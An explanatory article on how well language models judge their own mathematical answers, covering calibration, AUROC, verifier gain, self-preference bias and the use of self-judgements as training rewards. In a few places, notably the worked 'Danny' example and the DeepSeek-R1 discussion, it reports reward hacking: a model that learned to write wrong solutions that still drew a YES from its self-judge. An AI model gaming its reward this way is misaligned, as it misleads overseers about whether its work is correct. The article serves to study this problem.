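# How reliably language models judge their own mathematical answers, and what this means for rewards built on those judgements

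## What it means for a model to judge its own answer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can write a solution to a mathematics problem and then, given the problem and that solution, write a verdict on whether the answer is correct. The verdict is a self-judgement if the model produces it without access to a reference answer. Researchers study self-judgements because people who use a model's answers want to know which ones to trust, and because developers want to use the verdicts as rewards in training, so that a model can improve at mathematics without anyone supplying the right answers. Training is the more demanding use because of how a model produces answers.

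### One problem, from question to verdict

One problem in GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, involves a fast-food chain that delivers free on orders of at least $18. Danny has ordered two burgers at $3.20 each, two portions of fries at $1.90 each and two milkshakes at $2.40 each. How much more does he need to order to get free delivery? His food costs $6.40 + $3.80 + $4.80 = $15, so he needs to order $3 more.

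A model writes its solution in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and the answer it produces is called the greedy answer. The same question gives the same text each time, unless small numerical differences between runs change which token is most probable. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and one unusual token early in the solution can change everything after it. Ten sampled answers to Danny's problem might be seven 3s, two 12s and a 5.

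To get a verdict, Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, put the problem, the full solution and the final answer into a new prompt that asks "Is the answer correct?" and tells the model to respond with YES or NO. They print one solution to Danny's problem that ends in the wrong answer, 12. It gives the 12 before any working, then puts the bill at $18 and writes that 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. The solution comes from late in a training run, after the model had learned to produce text that draws a YES, so it doesn't represent ordinary mistakes. But it does show that a judge has to catch a wrong answer even when it is in the right format and follows what looks like working.

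A researcher who collects one greedy answer per problem, and the model's verdict on each, finds out whether the model can tell the problems it got wrong from the ones it got right. A model could do fairly well at this just by recognising which problems look hard. That doesn't help it choose among sampled answers to Danny's problem, some of them 3 and some 12, because the problem is equally hard in every case. Training needs a judge that rates the 3s higher. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model restricted to greedy decoding could not improve itself this way at all, because it would produce only one answer to each problem.

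### The forms a verdict takes

The simplest self-judgement is a single word. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) have the judge reason step by step and then write "correct" or "incorrect". Song and colleagues also use a score from 1 to 10, with a justification. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ask for confidence as a percentage or, in another version, as a phrase from a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which they convert to a number between 0 and 1.

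Other methods use the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies, instead of the reply it writes. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the first large study of self-judgement, took the probability of the reply "True", usually written P(True), as the model's confidence in its answer. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) does the same with "Yes" and "No". Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The confidence is 0.72 divided by 0.90, the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which gives 0.80. This method takes little compute because it needs only one token, but the model can't redo the calculation before it judges the answer.

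A judge can also choose between two answers. Song and colleagues run a knockout tournament in which the judge compares sampled answers to one problem in pairs and picks a winner from each pair. Such a choice only ranks the two answers, so one still advances when both are wrong.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. It then judges each of its answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
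|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 57 of 60, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 57 acceptances and 16 rejections out of 100, or 73%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 57 of 81, or 70.4%.

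An accuracy of 73% is only 13 points higher than a judge would score by calling every answer correct, because 60 of the 100 answers are correct. This baseline rises as the solver improves. If the model solved 95 of the problems, a judge that always said yes would score 95%. Published accuracies can therefore be hard to interpret. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that most of its models verify their own responses with an accuracy between 60% and 80%, but whether that is good depends on how many of the responses were correct.

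Precision also depends on the solver's accuracy. If the judge's two rates stay the same but the problems are harder, so that the model solves only 20 in 100, the judge accepts 19 correct answers and 48 wrong ones, and precision falls to 28%. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract the solver's accuracy from the judge's precision and call the difference verifier gain. In the table it is 10.4 percentage points. They interpret it as the improvement from drawing new answers until the judge accepts one, and across 144 pairings of solver and judge it predicted the improvement they measured with up to ten draws. Verifier gain still pools all the problems, so a judge can raise its precision by rejecting nearly every answer to the hard ones, which doesn't help pick out the right answer to any of them.

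When a model judges its answers with scores or probabilities, the rates above depend on the cut-off for accepting an answer. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5.

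AUROC also works for yes-or-no verdicts. The table contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The judge accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one in 912 pairs, does the reverse in 72, and gives both the same verdict in 1,416. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (912 + 708) / 2,400 = 0.675. The judge that always says yes ties on every pair and gets 0.5, which is no better than chance. Small choices in how a verdict is read out can change AUROC considerably. When Xie and colleagues divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.657 to 0.773 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but barely changed for the four other models they tested.

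An AUROC computed from greedy answers, one per problem, compares answers to different problems, so a judge can score well just by spotting hard problems. For training, the judge must be able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones to the same problem, which only comparisons within a problem can test.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) applies this to rewards, so that about 80% of the responses that score 0.8 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers within each confidence bin, averaged across bins with larger bins weighted more.

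Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 50 of its 100 answers, of which 35 are correct, and 60% to the other 50, of which 25 are correct. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.15. Replacing every 90% with 70% and every 60% with 50% reduces the calibration error to zero but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order of the answers stays the same. A judge that assigns 60% to every answer is also perfectly calibrated on this set, since 60 of the 100 answers are correct, but its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

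### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. In mathematics the reward often comes from an answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model puts its final answer in a box and a fixed rule checks it. DeepSeek chose not to score reasoning tasks with a neural network because it had found such scorers vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the correctness it is meant to measure does not.

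A self-judged reward replaces the rule with the model's verdict. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on GSM8K both ways, changing only the reward. With the answer key, a solution to Danny's problem earns 1 if it ends in 3 and 0 otherwise. Without the key, it earns the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to YES, which is close to zero when that probability is near 100%, about −0.7 at 50% and about −2.3 at 10%. The number 3 enters this calculation only if the model has written it, so a solution ending in 12 with a confident YES earns more than one ending in 3 with a doubtful YES.

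Developers have models judge their own answers mostly because answer keys are scarce. Proofs and open-ended answers have no final number for a rule to match. Human grading is expensive, and Song and colleagues add that it may offer little where models already outperform people. A stronger model could do the grading, but the developer of the strongest model does not have a stronger one. The model itself is always available. Large developers already use this approach. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own reward model, grading against written criteria, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gets part of its reward from comparing its own answers in pairs. They also note that neither developer has reported whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

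Rentschler and Roberts train with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, as do Agnihotri and Kapoor. For each problem, the model samples a group of answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, six in Rentschler and Roberts's runs), and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A judge that gives every answer in the group the same mark therefore gives no training signal for that problem, even if the mark is a perfectly accurate estimate of how hard the problem is.

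### Easier to check, or the same mistake twice?

There are decent reasons to expect self-judgement to work and decent reasons to expect it to fail.

A model might judge its own answers well because checking is easier than solving. Finding a root of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 may take several steps, but anyone given x = 3 can substitute it and see that 27 − 54 + 33 − 6 = 0. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes models as widely observed to verify answers better than they generate them, and connects this to computational complexity theory, in which finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. Its formal result is narrower because it concerns how probable a response is, and a highly probable response can still be wrong. The result is that finding the response to which a model assigns the highest probability is very hard in the worst case, while computing the probability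 of a given response is easy.

The advantage also varies with the problem. In Danny's case, a judge can check the 3 only by adding up the order again, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

A model may miss its own errors because the same network solves the problem and judges the answer. If it reads "2 large fries" as one portion while solving, it may well do so again while checking. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may also be biased towards their own patterns of reasoning, and that training may strengthen this bias. The clearest example comes from outside mathematics. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, it made the same error,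 or one compatible with it, in 79% of cases. Medical images are probably close to a worst case because a model can't check its reading of a scan by substituting it into an equation, so this figure should not be applied to algebra.

Even different models often make the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models, based largely on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two random errors would match a third of the time, so chance explains part of that agreement but leaves a good part unexplained. Two attempts by the same model would probably share errors at least as often.

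Both cases can be true of one model. It may reject many careless slips in its sampled answers and still accept the mistake it makes most often. In the table's terms, easy checking should lower the false positive rate, while shared mistakes should keep it high on the wrong answers the model produces repeatedly. Those wrong answers matter most in training because they make up much of the groups from which the model learns.

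## Self-judgements checked against answer keys

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models questions with known answers, asked the models whether their own answers were right, and compared these judgements with the answer key. Most later studies use the same method. The models in the 2022 study had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and the tasks included simple arithmetic, GSM8K, trivia and programming. The models sampled their answers at temperature 1, which leaves their token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour likelier tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

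Without worked examples in the prompt, the model's confidence, P(True), was usually near 50%, so calibration was poor, although right answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones. Twenty examples improved calibration a good deal and AUROC much less. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. The smaller models' calibration on GSM8K and arithmetic means little, because they got nearly every problem wrong and could look well calibrated by giving every answer a probability near zero.

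Self-judgement improved when the model saw five of its own samples before judging one of them. Some of the improvement is probably a form of majority voting, as two examples from the prompt suggest. For 33 + 4, the samples are 37, 37, 40, 36 and 37, and the answer to judge is 37. For 33 × 849, the samples are five different numbers, and the answer to judge is 28,347 (the right one is 28,017). A judge could get both verdicts right just by noticing whether the samples agree. The samples helped a lot on arithmetic and other short answers but less on GSM8K, where each sample is a whole written solution and agreement is harder to see.

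Kadavath and colleagues also trained the largest model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. On arithmetic, which was part of this training, the predictions separated the questions it usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.987. The AUROC was 0.752 on GSM8K, which was not part of the training. A model can therefore get a fairly good AUROC just by recognising which problems are hard.

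### Self-checking compared with checking by other models

Lu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They came from Meta's Llama 3 family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The nine benchmarks were GSM8K, 963 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME, a competition for strong high-school students), matrix multiplication, Sudoku, logic puzzles and four tests of general or specialist knowledge. The models solved problems and judged answers at temperature 0.7, so the answers are sampled, though the results pool them across problems.

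The judge's prompt describes a teacher marking a student's answer. A model judging itself therefore had no label telling it whose work it was reading, and any favour it showed had to come from the text. (Changing the label is a separate experiment, which a later section covers.)

The main measure is verifier gain, the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy, which was 10.4 points in the 100-problem table. If *a* is the solver's accuracy, *t* the judge's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate, then

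precision = *a·t* / (*a·t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*)

The gain is positive whenever the judge is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and it cannot exceed the share of problems the solver gets wrong.

Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking other models' answers, using the 21 models that had been through post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and, increasingly, to reason at length. Models gained least from judging their own answers, slightly more from judging those of relatives in the same family, and most from judging those of other families. Better solvers did not gain more from checking themselves. They accepted a larger share of their own and their relatives' wrong answers, but a slightly smaller share of other families'. Self-checking gave almost no gain for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the strongest in the study, but still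 helped Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

The researchers tested whether similarity between models explained this. They converted solutions from 12 models into vectors representing wording and content, then measured the average similarity of each pair of models. Across 108 pairs from different families and 24 from the same family, judges accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose in the cross-family pairs. A different measure of similarity, based on the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text, showed the same trend.

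Reasoning training reduced the net gain from self-checking. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both have versions from before and after post-training, which included GRPO in both cases. The post-trained versions solved more problems and rejected fewer of their own correct answers, but they also accepted more of their own wrong ones. They became better at judging answers from other model families.

### Does checking while solving explain it?

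Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one of these phrases appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The 100-problem table shows how this could work. The judge rejects 16 of the 40 wrong answers. Suppose the solver catches and fixes those same 16 mistakes while working. It then gets 76 problems right, and the remaining 24 errors are the ones the judge misses. The false positive rate rises from 60% to 100%, and verifier gain drops from 10.4 points to slightly below zero, even though the judge has become no worse at spotting mistakes.

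This explanation seems plausible, and it would account for both the vanishing gain and the greater acceptance of errors. But the evidence for it is fairly weak, because a single "wait" counts as self-checking even if the model then corrects nothing, and the four model families compared differ in many other ways. A better test would stop a reasoning model from checking its work mid-solution and see whether the separate check became useful again.

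These results may also reflect differences in solver strength rather than favouritism. A strong model that judges other families is often judging weaker solvers, which have more room to improve. A judge with the table's rates adds 10.4 points to a solver that is right 60% of the time, but only 3.4 points to one that is right 90% of the time.

The acceptance rates also depend on whose mistakes the judge sees. Kadavath and colleagues found that judges of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. A strong model judging its own answers sees only a strong model's mistakes, which are probably subtler. The link with resemblance fits favouritism better, but it could also arise if two strong reasoning models write alike and make mistakes that are hard for any judge to catch.

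A model may accept its remaining wrong answers because it favours its own reasoning or because it has already found all the errors it can. Either way, training with a self-judged reward would reward those answers.

Mathematics is still a relatively good case for verification. Verifier gains were higher on GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and the logic puzzles than on the knowledge tests, whichever model did the checking. Lu and colleagues point out that checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it, while a filled-in Sudoku is quick to check. Their main comparisons average over all nine benchmarks, which probably understates how much a model can gain from checking its own mathematics.

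### Error rates on single answers

A single model's verdicts can be lopsided in ways that averages across many models don't show. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge its own answers with a single "yes" or "no", using 100 problems from each benchmark and sampling mostly at temperature 1. MATH contains high-school competition problems, and TheoremQA contains university-level questions that require a theorem. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported rates.

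| GPT-4 judging itself | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of always saying yes | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 84.4% | 93.7% | 93.4% | 0.9 points |
| MATH | 91.1% | 53.9% | 70.7% | 54.7% | 12.4 points |
| TheoremQA | 94.5% | 76.8% | 54.7% | 44.2% | 5.2 points |

GPT-4 judged its own GSM8K answers with 93.7% accuracy, but it would have scored 93.4% by approving all of them. Its judgements were much more useful on MATH, where it made more errors and caught nearly half of them. On TheoremQA, the hardest of the three, it accepted most of its errors, as it had on GSM8K. These rates should not be assumed to hold for current reasoning models, because GPT-4 is an old model and a one-word verdict left it no room to redo the calculation. But the pattern of accepting nearly all right answers and most wrong ones does recur.

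*RL of Thoughts* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of an error that the model missed when assessing its own work. The problem says that x³ − 3x² + 4x − 1 is a factor of x⁹ + px⁶ + qx³ + r and asks for p, q and r. Partway through, the model derived the equation 3q = 24p − 36, and when asked to assess its work so far, it marked the step as correct. The correct values are p = 6, q = 31 and r = −1, which make the left side 93 and the right side 108. This check is easy with the final answer, but the model had to judge the equation before it had one.

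Xie and colleagues tested newer and mostly smaller models on GSM8K. They used one answer per problem and measured confidence from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The counts of wrong answers below are based on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems. The last column gives the calibration error of a judge that is 100% sure of every answer, which equals the solver's error rate.

| Model | Problems solved | Wrong answers | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error if always certain |
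|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 65.4% | 456 | 0.734 | 0.137 | 0.346 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.1% | 184 | 0.686 | 0.121 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.5% | 99 | 0.773 | 0.069 | 0.075 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.9% | 94 | 0.801 | 0.045 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3 30B | 96.4% | 48 | 0.787 | 0.026 | 0.036 |

Calibration seems to improve steadily down the table. Most of the improvement comes from the solvers getting more answers right, since a judge that always reports full confidence becomes better calibrated too. Qwen3 4B, with an error of 0.069, barely beats such a judge. Xie and colleagues find that confidence tends to fall towards 0 or jump to nearly 1, with little in between, and they attribute this to reinforcement learning.

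The AUROCs, between 0.69 and 0.80, are clearly better than guessing, but they don't establish that the judge has found anything wrong in the solutions. Anthropic's 2022 model got 0.752 on the same benchmark from the questions alone. The comparison is loose because that model was trained to make the prediction, and it scored questions instead of answers.

### Are small models better judges of themselves?

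If strong models make mistakes that are hard to catch, weak models might judge themselves fairly well. Some recent results seem to support this.

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested five models, which answered knowledge questions greedily and judged each answer as true or false. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects including mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 56% right and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.62. Ministral-3-3B, a much smaller model, got 35% right but had an AUROC of 0.67. On medical entrance questions, GPT-4.1 was twice as accurate as Ministral, but their AUROCs were nearly equal. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 had the higher AUROC, 0.71 against 0.57. The researchers also tried methods that use several samples, and concluded that bigger models give better answers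 but not more reliable confidence.

*The Riddle of Reflection* (P M, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper contrast when it tested five models on riddles in seven Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most riddles but recognised only 4.3% of its wrong answers as wrong, while Llama 4 Scout, one of the weakest models, recognised 42.1%. The 42.1% is hard to interpret alone, because a model that rejected all its answers would recognise 100% of its errors. Riddles are also a poor guide to mathematics, because a model that has settled on a clever but wrong interpretation has no calculation to redo.

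The results on mathematics are less favourable to small models. Gemma 3 4B had the lowest AUROC of the five models in the table above, well below that of the 12B version. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models judged answers better, even their own.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the judge's skill from the difficulty of the answers it judges. A small model is usually a worse judge, but its mistakes are cruder and so easier to catch. When it judges only its own answers, these two effects offset each other, and on knowledge questions they may roughly cancel. This is fairly good news for someone who wants a small model to flag doubtful answers, but less encouraging for training. As a model improves, its mistakes also become subtler, so its judgement has to improve just to stay as reliable.

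### Choosing among its own samples

Asking a model to pick the best of several of its own answers to one problem is a more direct test of what training needs. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, did this with 14 models on GSM8K. In the version they illustrate, each model samples four answers and then chooses one. They compared the accuracy of the chosen answers with that of answers picked at random from the same samples.

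The choice changed accuracy by between −5.9 and +2.2 percentage points, with an average of −0.8. Llama 2 70B Chat did worst, falling from 42.5% to 36.6%, so picking at random would have been more accurate. GPT-4-turbo rose from 93.6% to 94.3% and Llama 3 70B Instruct from 92.2% to 92.8%. None of the gains on GSM8K was statistically significant. Putting two or three times as many worked examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem for the Llama 2 Chat models.

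The models chose better when the researchers multiplied or divided the wrong candidates by 100. So the models could use the format and reject an answer of an absurd size, but they struggled with their own ordinary mistakes, which are the ones that matter in training.

Some features of the test make the models look worse than they are. If all the samples are right, or all wrong, the choice can't change the score. That must be true of most problems for a model at 93.6%, so a gain of 0.7 points could reflect quite good judgement on the few problems where the samples differ. A reply in the wrong format also counted as choosing the worst candidate, although this was usually rare. And Jiang and colleagues use "choosing is no better than generating" as their null hypothesis, so a non-significant result supports it only weakly. The large losses among the Llama 2 Chat models are harder to explain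 in these ways. The stronger models seem to choose slightly better than chance.

Wang and colleagues report a small experiment that avoids the problem of identical samples. They took 80 questions and kept one right and one wrong GPT-3.5 solution to each, so a judge that ignored the solutions would score 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 50.6% when judging its own work. When it reasoned before giving a verdict, it scored 54.4%. GPT-4 scored about 79% on the same solutions, with or without reasoning first.

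With only 160 solutions, the margins of error are wide, but GPT-3.5's result is what we would expect if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones to the same question. GPT-4's result shows that the errors could be detected, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4 would detect its own.

Even when a model judges its own answers poorly, its confidence in them can improve a majority vote. Wang and colleagues weighted each sampled answer by the model's confidence in it before taking the majority. This did better than the plain majority on GSM8K and MATH but worse on their other three benchmarks, including TheoremQA.

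### Where the answer key falls short

All these tests need wrong answers, and good solvers produce few. Qwen3 30B gave only 48 on the whole GSM8K test set. If it accepted 60% of them as correct, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, too wide to tell a mediocre judge from a rather bad one. The strongest models in the studies above, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, date from 2025, and their successors will make even fewer errors on grade-school problems. Harder benchmarks help, although Lu and colleagues suspect that some models were trained on problems like those from AIME.

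Mistakes in the answer key matter more when the model makes few errors. Suppose 30 of a model's answers don't match the key, but the model is wrong in only 20 of these cases and the key is wrong in the other 10. A perfect judge would reject the 20 wrong answers and accept the 10 right ones, so its measured false positive rate would be 33%. A judge that accepts 60% of wrong answers and all right ones would accept 12 of the 20 and all of the other 10. Its measured rate would be 22 out of 30, or 73%.

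If the GSM8K key were wrong on even 1% of its problems, those 13 problems could account for more than a quarter of Qwen3 30B's 48 apparent errors. This share grows as solvers improve, because they make fewer real errors while the errors in the key remain. Anyone reporting how often a strong model accepts its own wrong answers should first check those answers by hand, which isn't much work because there are so few.

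A correct key can also mislead, because it covers only the final answer. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check solutions that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote to 146 competition problems. The final answer matched the key in 117 cases (80.1%), but the reasoning was sound in only 58 (39.7%). Common faults included guessing from a pattern and assuming the thing to be proved. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, 13 of 31 answers matched, but none had sound reasoning.

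A strict judge that rejected all 59 correct answers that had unsound reasoning would have a true positive rate of only 50% against this key, while a judge that read only the last line could score perfectly. Which judge is better depends on whether the developer wants correct answers or sound arguments, and for a proof only the argument matters.

A judge must follow every step of a proof, because it can't check one by substituting a number. Guo and colleagues tested several models as graders on the 146 problems plus 58 proof problems. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got an F1 score of 75.9% for spotting flawed solutions. F1 combines the share of flawed solutions that the judge catches with the share of its objections that are justified. Checking one step at a time raised the score to 83.4%.

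The first score is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that called every solution to the 146 answer-finding problems flawed would score about 75%. Gemini was also grading other models' work. A model that grades its own proof may well be misled by the same step that misled it when it wrote the proof.

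## Do models favour their own wrong answers over another model's right ones?

Researchers test whether a model accepts its own wrong answers because it favours its own work or because it can't find the mistakes. They give it another model's answer to the same problem and ask which of the two is better.

Suppose one model's solution to Danny's problem ends in 12 and another model's ends in 3. If the first model then judges both solutions and picks its own, the answer key shows that it chose wrongly. News summaries have no answer key, so a judge that prefers its own summary may be biased or may have written the better one. Much of the early work on self-preference ran into this difficulty.

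Both answers are to the same problem, so recognising which problems are hard also doesn't help the judge choose between them. This makes the test closer to the comparisons needed in training, although those are between several answers from one model, while the test compares answers from two models.

### Deserved and undeserved preferences

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as judges, each comparing its own answers with those of seven other models. The judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The seven other models ranged from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks were MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and tests of factual knowledge and programming.

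All the judges and opponents used greedy decoding for their answers, and the judges also used it for their verdicts. Each verdict was a single letter: A or B for the better answer, or T for a tie. The prompt doesn't reveal which model wrote each answer. For the mathematics problems, the instruction is to evaluate the answers' "quality", with no mention of correctness.

Judges often favour the first or second answer because of its position, so Chen and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. An answer won if the judge picked it both times, or picked it once and called a tie once. If the judge picked a different answer each time, the result was a tie.

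The answer key can only show which answer is better in pairs with exactly one right answer. When the judge picks its own answer in these pairs, the self-preference is legitimate if that answer is right and harmful if it is wrong. The two rates have different denominators. The legitimate rate is how often the judge's answer was right when it picked its own. The harmful rate is how often the judge picked its own answer when the other model's was right.

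Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's in 400 pairs where only one answer is right, and its own answer is the right one in 390. It picks its own answer in 370 of those 390 pairs and in 9 of the other 10. The legitimate rate, the share of its picks of its own answer that are right, is 370 out of 379, or 98%. The harmful rate, the share of pairs with a wrong answer of its own in which it still picks that answer, is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Both rates can be high because a strong solver is seldom wrong when the other model is right.

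Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate judge in the study, had similar results on MATH500, with a legitimate rate of 97.3% and a harmful rate of 86.2%. It chose its own answer 55.2% of the time across all the problems, including those that both models got right or both got wrong.

Chen and colleagues also found that models better at solving problems were better at judging answers. Across the 11 models, accuracy at solving MATH500 problems correlated at 0.795 with accuracy at picking the right answer from a pair. They conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better.

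The correlation between solving and judging is weaker evidence of judging skill than it looks. In the 400-pair example, a judge that always picked its own answer without reading either one would be right 97.5% of the time. A weak solver that did the same would usually be wrong. Some correlation would therefore appear even if none of the models could judge. Qwen2.5-72B's results fit this. It picked the right answer in 98.8% of pairs against Mistral 7B, but only 76.4% against GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

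The 86.2% also needs some care because it is an unweighted average of the rates against seven opponents, which were 100% for five of them, 53.3% for GPT-4o and 50% for Mistral Small. Weak opponents rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so some of the 100% figures must rest on very few cases. The one for Phi-3.5 may rest on none, because another table in the same paper gives Qwen2.5-72B a legitimate rate of 100% against that model, which rules out any harmful choice.

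Suppose there were two such cases against each of the five weaker opponents, 15 against GPT-4o and 10 against Mistral Small. Qwen2.5-72B would have chosen its own wrong answer in 23 of 35 cases, or 66%, but the average of its rates against the seven opponents would be 86%.

Harmful self-preference tended to rise with solving ability, but it also differed a lot between model families. None of the four Llama models had a rate above 40%. The rate was 34.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the better judges, and 56.5% for the much smaller Gemma 2 9B.

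Studies of open-ended tasks disagree about whether stronger models are more biased. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of wins that a judge gave itself with the share that a panel of three other models gave it. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points and the 14B version by 2.1. This can be consistent with the mathematics results, because a larger model is wrong less often and so has fewer chances to overrate itself, even if it does so in a larger share of those cases. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. More capable models were often no less biased, and some were more biased.

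### Replacing the judge's mistake with another model's

Harmful self-preference could still have little to do with who wrote the answer. Every case behind the 86.2% involves a problem that the judge got wrong and so probably doesn't understand well. The judge might pick a wrong answer over a right one whoever had written it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the wrong answer. Using Danny's problem, with invented probabilities, the method works like this:

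1. Take a problem that the judge got wrong and its opponent got right. The judge answered 12 and the opponent 3. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own 12. Say this is 60%.
2. Find a third model that also got the problem wrong, perhaps with a 5. Put its solution in place of the judge's and keep the opponent's 3. Record the probability that the judge votes for the 5. If several models got the problem wrong, repeat this for each and take the average. Say this is 55%.
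3. Subtract the second number from the first. The judge has a surplus of 5 points for its own mistake. Average the surplus over all such problems and test whether it is above zero.

A judge that is merely confused by the problem should vote for each wrong answer about equally often. Roytburg and colleagues applied the method to the same 11 judges, seven opponents and 500 problems that Chen and colleagues used.

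| Judge | Problems | Vote for its own wrong answer | Surplus over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24 | 49.1% | +12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 49.7% | +9.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 | 42.7% | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71 | 48.1% | −1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 106 | 40.8% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73 | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28 | 35.7% | −2.8 |
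| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 129 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 144 | 30.6% | −5.1 |

Seven of the 11 judges have a surplus below zero, meaning they voted for other models' mistakes slightly more readily than for their own. The measured self-preference shrank by 98.76% on average, but judges with a negative surplus count as reductions of more than 100% and offset those that kept some of their preference. The typical judge lost almost all of its measured self-preference, while the strongest, Qwen2.5-72B, kept 37%.

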